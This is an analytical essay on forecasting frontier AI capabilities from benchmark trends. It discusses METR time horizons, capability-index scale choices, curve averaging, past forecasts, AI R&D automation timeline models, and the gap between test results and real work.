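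There is also evidence against this explanation. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in early 2025, so the acceleration would have to date from when companies scaled up the training, not from the first reasoning model. Outsiders can't see when that scale-up happened. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although a company could move compute toward reinforcement learning without its total compute growing any faster. METR's estimate that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration concerns October 2026, so it can be right even if AI played little part a year earlier.

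More data could help distinguish between the two readings. If Anthropic had a single delayed change, its line should stay roughly straight after late 2025, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI systems are increasingly speeding up their own development, its line should keep getting steeper. A year of noisy scores isn't enough to tell which is happening, and nostalgebraist describes the data since the break as sparse.

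### Whether "faster" depends on the scale

A more basic objection applies to every claim of acceleration on a latent scale. The scale has no natural unit, so the frontier may appear to speed up only because the scale is stretched in that range.

Changing the index's zero point or unit size doesn't affect the ratio between slopes. Doubling every ECI value, for example, would double every slope. METR's figure of 1.9 therefore doesn't depend on which AI models anchor the index.

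A change that stretches some parts of the scale more than others can affect whether growth appears to speed up. Suppose a frontier stands at 116, 123, 130, 144 and 158 in successive years, so its growth doubles from 7 points a year to 14. On another scale that halves every distance above 130, the same frontier would stand at 116, 123, 130, 137 and 144, growing by a steady 7 points a year. Both scales could predict every benchmark score equally well, as long as the curves that connect capability to scores changed with them.

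The only reason to prefer the original scale is the assumption that every benchmark has a logistic curve. The evidence for that assumption is weak, since a straight line predicted left-out scores about as well in Ho and colleagues' test. dprkay also worries that an index may tend toward straight lines whatever the underlying progress, because designers keep making benchmarks that are just hard enough for the latest AI models.

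The choice of scale can greatly change how large a speedup looks, as an example in Anthropic's policy shows. Baseline progress in the example multiplies effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by 9 in a year, and the doubled rate multiplies it by 81. On a logarithmic scale, the doubled rate produces exactly two years of baseline progress in one year. In plain units, effective compute grows by 80 times its starting level instead of 8, a gain ten times as large. Anthropic's choice of the logarithmic scale is reasonable, but the scores don't determine which scale to use.

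Time horizons are measured in hours, which have a meaning of their own, but the shape of their trend still depends on the scale used. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion, a gain of 0.55 capability units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6. A frontier that rises by 0.55 units every year therefore grows at a constant rate in capability units and in the logarithm of hours, but gains more hours each year than the year before.

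Some claims hold on any scale that keeps the AI models in the same order.

| Claim | Holds after a change of zero or unit | Holds on any scale with the same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
| The frontier gains 14 points a year | No | No |
| Growth is 1.9 times as fast as before | Yes | No |
| Progress follows a straight line | Yes | No |
| One developer reached a given level six months before another | Yes | Yes |
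| One developer crossed the same range in half the time another took | Yes | Yes |

The last row lets us compare speeds of progress without relying on a unit. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI went from 1.77 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 2.51 with o3 in April 2025. Over almost the same eleven months, Anthropic went from 1.81 with the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.26 with Claude Opus 4. The starting points are too close to tell apart, but OpenAI finished well ahead, so it progressed faster in that period on any scale that ranks the models in the same order.

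The same reasoning can test whether a bend comes from the scale. If the scale were stretched above a certain level, every developer's line would bend when it reached that level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 both scored above OpenAI's o1-mini on Ho and colleagues' scale in the first half of 2025, but nostalgebraist sees no bend in Anthropic's trend until the end of that year. The two companies' lines bent at different levels, so a single stretched region can't explain both accelerations.

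Anthropic's twofold threshold can't pass such a test because it compares the company's progress at today's capabilities with its progress at lower ones. Anthropic will never cover the same range of capabilities both with and without AI's help, so whether the ratio exceeds 2 will always depend partly on how the index spaces the levels between old and new AI models.

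## From trend to forecast

A trend line gives a single date for each level of capability, but a forecast should give a probability for every date. To turn a trend line into a forecast, a forecaster has to allow for error in the fitted line, the scatter of AI models around it, the chance that the line has the wrong shape, and the difference between test results and ordinary work.

The example below uses invented numbers to show how much each of these adds. Suppose the leading AI models have a time horizon of 16 hours, which has been doubling every four months, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 1,024 hours, or about half a working year. That is six doublings away, so the line gives a date 24 months from now. The probability that the frontier has passed the target t years from now is

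P(t) = Φ((bt − g)/√(σ₀² + σᵦ²t² + σᵣ²))

Φ(x) is again the chance that a normally distributed value is below the point x standard deviations above its mean, b is the growth rate (3 doublings a year) and g is the distance to the target (6 doublings). The standard error is σ₀ = 0.5 doublings for the line's current height and σᵦ = 0.3 doublings a year for its slope. The leading AI model is typically σᵣ = 0.7 doublings above or below the line.

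The forecaster gives equal weight to three curve shapes, which average 2, 3 and 4 doublings a year from now on. The forecaster also guesses that horizons are 8 times shorter on ordinary work than on tests, but considers anything from no difference to a factor of 60 plausible.

| Uncertainty included so far | Median | 95% interval for the date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | |
| Error in the line's height and slope | 24 months | 19 to 31 months |
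| Scatter of AI models around the line | 24 months | 17 to 33 months |
| Shape of the curve | 24 months | 14 to 49 months |
| Step from tests to ordinary work | 36 months | 19 to 76 months |

The interval widens from 12 months to 57. Testing more AI models would narrow only the part that comes from uncertainty in the line's height and slope, which is less than a quarter of the final width. The interval extends further on the late side than on the early side, because a slowdown in growth delays the target date more than an equal speedup brings it forward. The target is 18 months away at 4 doublings a year and 36 months away at 2.

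### Four curves that agree about the past

The February 2026 forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested the effect of the choice of curve on real data. It reanalyzed METR's results on the version 1.1 tasks, up to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, with a Bayesian version of item response theory. The analysis assumes that a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random amount specific to that task, and that AI models' abilities scatter around a curve over time. The post tried four curves: a straight line (a constant doubling time), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off.

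All four fitted about equally well, with Brier scores (the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual results) of about 0.067. But they gave very different dates for the horizons below. The last two columns use 125 years because some forecasters associate that level with fully automated coding.

| Curve | One month, 50% success | 125 years, 50% success | 125 years, 80% success on a random task |
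|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) | Aug 2034 (Apr 2033 – Feb 2036) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) | Dec 2030 (Feb 2029 – Dec 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) | Sep 2031 (Sep 2029 – Mar 2035) |

The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which the author considers too narrow because the fit treats human times as exact. The S-curve is missing because it almost never reaches either level. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at some date, but the data did not move the estimate of that date from the prior.

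A METR researcher replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author then refitted the curves to all the data and found that they still fit about equally well, though all of them fit poorly at a kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

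Later evidence slightly favors acceleration. The straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1, while Kinniment and colleagues estimated 3.6 months in November. But they used new tasks, which may explain the difference.

The right curve may also depend on how we define the horizon. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's horizons probably grow exponentially, but that horizons measured relative to people probably grow hyperbolically and so would reach infinity at a finite date. According to the post, METR's method underestimates progress toward human-level performance because it requires the same success rate at every task length.

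### Tasks of equal length but unequal difficulty

The reanalysis also recalculated the 80% horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that an AI model completes 80% of the time. The result depends on how the calculation treats tasks that take people equally long but differ in difficulty for AI models. Suppose an AI model succeeds 98%, 80% and 20% of the time on three one-hour tasks. Its "typical" success rate is 80%, the rate on the middle task, and its "marginal" rate is 66%, the average over all three. The marginal rate is more useful for predicting success on a random one-hour task.

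The typical and marginal horizons differ widely because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. In the reanalysis, a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon is 21 minutes and the marginal one is 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published figure of about 15 minutes.

The spread in difficulty can't by itself shorten the horizon by a factor of 26. On a normal curve, 80% of tasks are less than 0.84 standard deviations harder than average, so averaging over difficulty should shorten the horizon by a factor of at most about 4.7^0.84, or 3.7. The rest of the gap probably comes from another feature of the fit, which lets tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong AI models from weak ones.

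The author first described METR's published 80% horizons as typical ones. The METR researcher objected that METR fits its curve to all attempts at both hard and easy tasks of each length, which makes the horizons closer to marginal ones. The author agreed that the original description was wrong but doubted that METR's horizons match either definition.

A statistician who does some work with METR had built a similar Bayesian fit, also with marginal horizons, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician guessed that the reanalysis had confused real variation among tasks with errors in experts' estimates of human times, which also make tasks of the same nominal length look more varied than they are. When METR checked its own assumptions in March 2026, reasonable alternative curves also raised the 80% horizons of recent AI models, by up to 100%.

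For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is about 5 minutes in the reanalysis, 42 minutes according to METR, and probably about 80 minutes in the statistician's fit. The forecasts differ much less. Moving from the typical to the marginal definition delays the 125-year date by about a year on the accelerating curves and by 20 months on the straight line, because it lowers every AI model's horizon by a similar factor without changing the growth rate.

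### Averaging the curves

A forecaster who can't choose between curves can combine them. If curve k assigns an outcome probability pₖ and has weight wₖ, the combined forecast is Σ wₖpₖ, where the weights add up to 1.

Bayesian model averaging sets each weight in proportion to the curve's prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the observed data. This assumes that one of the curves is the true one, and with enough data nearly all the weight goes to a single curve. Stacking instead looks for the weights that make the combination predict best. It leaves out each result in turn, records the probability that each curve gives to it, and maximizes

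Σᵢ ln(Σₖ wₖpₖ(yᵢ))

where yᵢ is the left-out result. Suppose curve A gave two past results probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and curve B gave them 0.1 and 0.4. Each curve gives the pair a probability of 0.04. An equal mixture gives each result 0.25, and the pair 0.0625, so it predicts better than either curve.

Stacking also handles near-duplicate curves better. The quadratic and the power law both accelerate and give similar forecasts. Weighting the three curves in the table equally gives the accelerating curves two thirds of the weight, and the average date for a 125-year horizon at 50% success is December 2030. If the straight line gets half the weight and the accelerating curves share the other half, the average moves to May 2031. Adding a copy of a curve doesn't affect stacking, because the copy can't improve the combined prediction.

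A forecast should include probabilities as well as an average date, because the trend may follow an S-curve and level off. If the S-curve gets 20% of the weight, there is a nearly 20% chance that the horizon never reaches 125 years, so no average date exists.

Neither method can show which curve will hold in the future, because both score the curves on past data. The four curves differed by at most about 6 points on the reanalysis's leave-one-out score, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities assigned to the left-out results. Converting that gap directly into weights would favor the best curve over the worst by about 400 to 1, which is far too confident. The score is also a weak test of the curve, because when one of an AI model's results is left out, its results on the other tasks still determine its ability, whatever the curve.

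A fairer test is to predict later AI models from earlier ones, as Epoch AI did in its April comparison of curves. But choosing weights for a two-year forecast requires a record of past two-year forecasts, and three years of dense data contain only one non-overlapping two-year period. Small differences between curves also grow quickly when the curves are extended. In the previous section's example, a straight line and a quadratic never differ by more than 2 points over a two-year record. Two years after the record ends, they are 16 points apart, which is more than a year of progress.

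The weights on the different curves have to come mostly from judgment about causes, such as whether AI is speeding up AI research or whether developers will run short of computing power. A forecaster should publish the weights and the date each curve gives, so that readers with different views can recalculate the forecast.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Few capability forecasts are old enough to check. Ho and colleagues' trend line, fitted to data up to September 2024, was slightly too low for the following year because reasoning models arrived. Some forecasts for 2025 were too high. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. METR's figure for GPT-5 that month was 2 hours 17 minutes.

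Greenblatt then estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. At that pace, GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes on the version 1.1 tasks would grow to about 9 hours in six months. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so the forecast was a little low but well inside the measurement's 95% interval.

A commenter on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, also doubted the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, because GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The curve implied 4 hours at the end of 2025. The commenter was right to doubt that number, since METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 42 minutes that November. But the failure of one steep curve didn't rule out acceleration in general, and the doubling time later fell.

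The best-documented forecasts are for METR's 50% horizon at the end of 2026.

| Forecast | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of January 2026 | Somewhat under 20 hours |
| Poll of METR staff, late 2025 | 68% chance of passing 16 hours, 29% chance of passing 32 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Median 24 hours, 20th to 80th percentile 15 to 40 hours |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours |
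| METR's measurement, November 20, 2026 | Up to 27 hours for public AI models, on new tasks |

The poll was informal, with 10 answers to one question and 12 to the other. Its probabilities were conditional on METR still reporting a comparable measure.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave up the January forecast after seven weeks, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, and Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

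So far the January forecast looks better. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, 27 hours on November 20 would grow to about 35 hours by the end of the year, inside the 15-to-40-hour range. Reaching 100 hours would take nearly seven months. However, the November figure comes from different, harder tasks, while Cotra's forecast was for tasks like those in the old suite. Cotra had warned that METR might be unable to measure horizons that long, so it may never be possible to test the March forecast properly.

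The March revision relied heavily on one noisy record. Opus 4.6's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra noted, and records tend to be overestimates. A forecaster can allow for this by refitting the whole trend with the new point and its error, instead of restarting the trend from the latest record.

Cotra also suggested that the curve could bend upward. People usually split month-long software projects into smaller pieces, so AI agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size by dividing them up. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because someone still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

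### What timeline models do with a trend

Timeline models turn capability trends into dates for events such as the automation of AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, describes one with only eight parameters. Its two main equations are

growth of S = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v(ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is how efficiently software uses computing power, C is the amount of computing power, L is human labor, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does half of all the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labor. E is the level of C × S at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises as C × S grows. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labor and computing power help, and β determines how much harder further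 improvements become.

Kwa assumes that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. Kwa estimates that in early 2026 software efficiency is growing 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. If growth stayed at that rate, going from 50% to 99% automation would take 2.7 years with 1/v at 1.5 and 7.5 years with 1/v at 4.2. In the full calculation, automation speeds up the research, and the median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

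Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact date. He also thinks a back-test is probably impossible, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

Kwa deliberately left time horizons out of his simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The original model has 33 parameters and used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would fully automate coding. According to Kwa, changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the one before, could move that date from 2028 to 2049.

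In an invented example, a trend has to rise from 27 hours to 125 working years, which takes about 13 doublings. If every doubling takes four months, the target is 4.3 years away. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the target is 2.5 years away, and if each takes 10% more, it is 8.2 years away. Forecasters can't measure a 10% change per doubling precisely from a few noisy doublings, so their priors largely determine the date. The AI Futures Project, which maintains the model, has since added two other inputs, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

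The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved by years in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the project's earlier model had. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather have alone than the best human researchers working without AI. Before that, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

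The largest single reason was the 1.7-fold speedup from AI that Lifland and colleagues had derived from METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculated it by raising the twofold acceleration to the power of 0.8, the share of the acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

The median date was February 2027 among the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, and later among those that also had a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

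Matching the simulations to 1.7 takes METR's central estimate as given, but METR's plausible range for the total acceleration, 1.3 to 3, converts to speedups from AI of 1.2 to 2.4. Weighting each simulated future by how probable it makes METR's estimate would move the date less, because futures with a smaller speedup were much more common in the simulations and many would keep some weight. A result so unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong, though Lifland and colleagues could not reach strong conclusions about where.

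### From test tasks to ordinary work

A forecast about the world also has to convert test results into success at real jobs, and Naam argues that forecasters get this step badly wrong. In his comparison of matched AI models, horizons converted from the ECI at 80% success are 33 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those measured inside Google. With the strongest AI model as of September 1, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

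The ratio of 133 depends partly on the conversion. METR's own measurement gives a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours for public AI models. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about an eighth of its 50% horizon. At the same proportion, the best public AI model would have had an 80% horizon of about 3.5 hours in November, about 17 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The remaining factor of about 8 in the ratio comes from the conversion and the choice of AI model, not from a difference between METR's tasks and OpenAI's work.

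The choice of 80% success also matters. Naam's reply to critics covers the objection that some tasks inside a company may be impossible. If 15% of them are, perhaps because the request was confused, an AI agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, the impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of 10, but the 50% horizon by only 1.8.

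At 50% success the gap is smaller. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, so their 50% horizon is probably a little under three hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is about ten times that, though the two figures may describe different AI models. The Rundown AI also notes that the success charts for the OpenAI data, which come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), leave out uncertain outcomes, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

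A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing the rate of progress. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold gap means a delay of 12 months and a 33-fold gap means 18 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the converted horizons did. If so, the benchmark trend overstates the rate of progress as well as the level. But researchers tend to give better agents harder work, which would also make the internal horizon rise more slowly, and five months is a short period for distinguishing between the two explanations.

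The time horizon also depends on the kind of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but on 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained AI model). If both kinds of task took people equally long, METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 would give time horizons that differ by a factor of more than 50. A single horizon for "real work" therefore misses differences as large as those between real work and tests.

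METR expects its tasks to overstate real ability. It says developers can train an AI model on any task that a computer can grade, and do so extensively. To avoid overstating ability, METR would have to make its gradable tasks more realistic than the developers' own training tasks.

METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If half of an agent's passing solutions failed this stricter standard at every task length, the agent would have no 50% horizon, because even a perfect pass rate on the tests would give it a success rate of only 50%. Dividing a benchmark horizon by a fixed factor can't describe a gap like that. METR adds that better prompting or human feedback might improve the agents' results.

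Good scores also don't show which of two AI models will do better at a particular job. In Epoch AI's November 2026 test on tasks from its own staff's work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are nearly tied on the ECI. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that gap would correspond to about 9 ECI points, or nearly eight months of frontier progress. Hand-graded tests are usually small, so chance may explain part of the gap. But even if the ECI trend were exactly right, a company forecasting when AI could take over one of its jobs could easily be wrong by several months.
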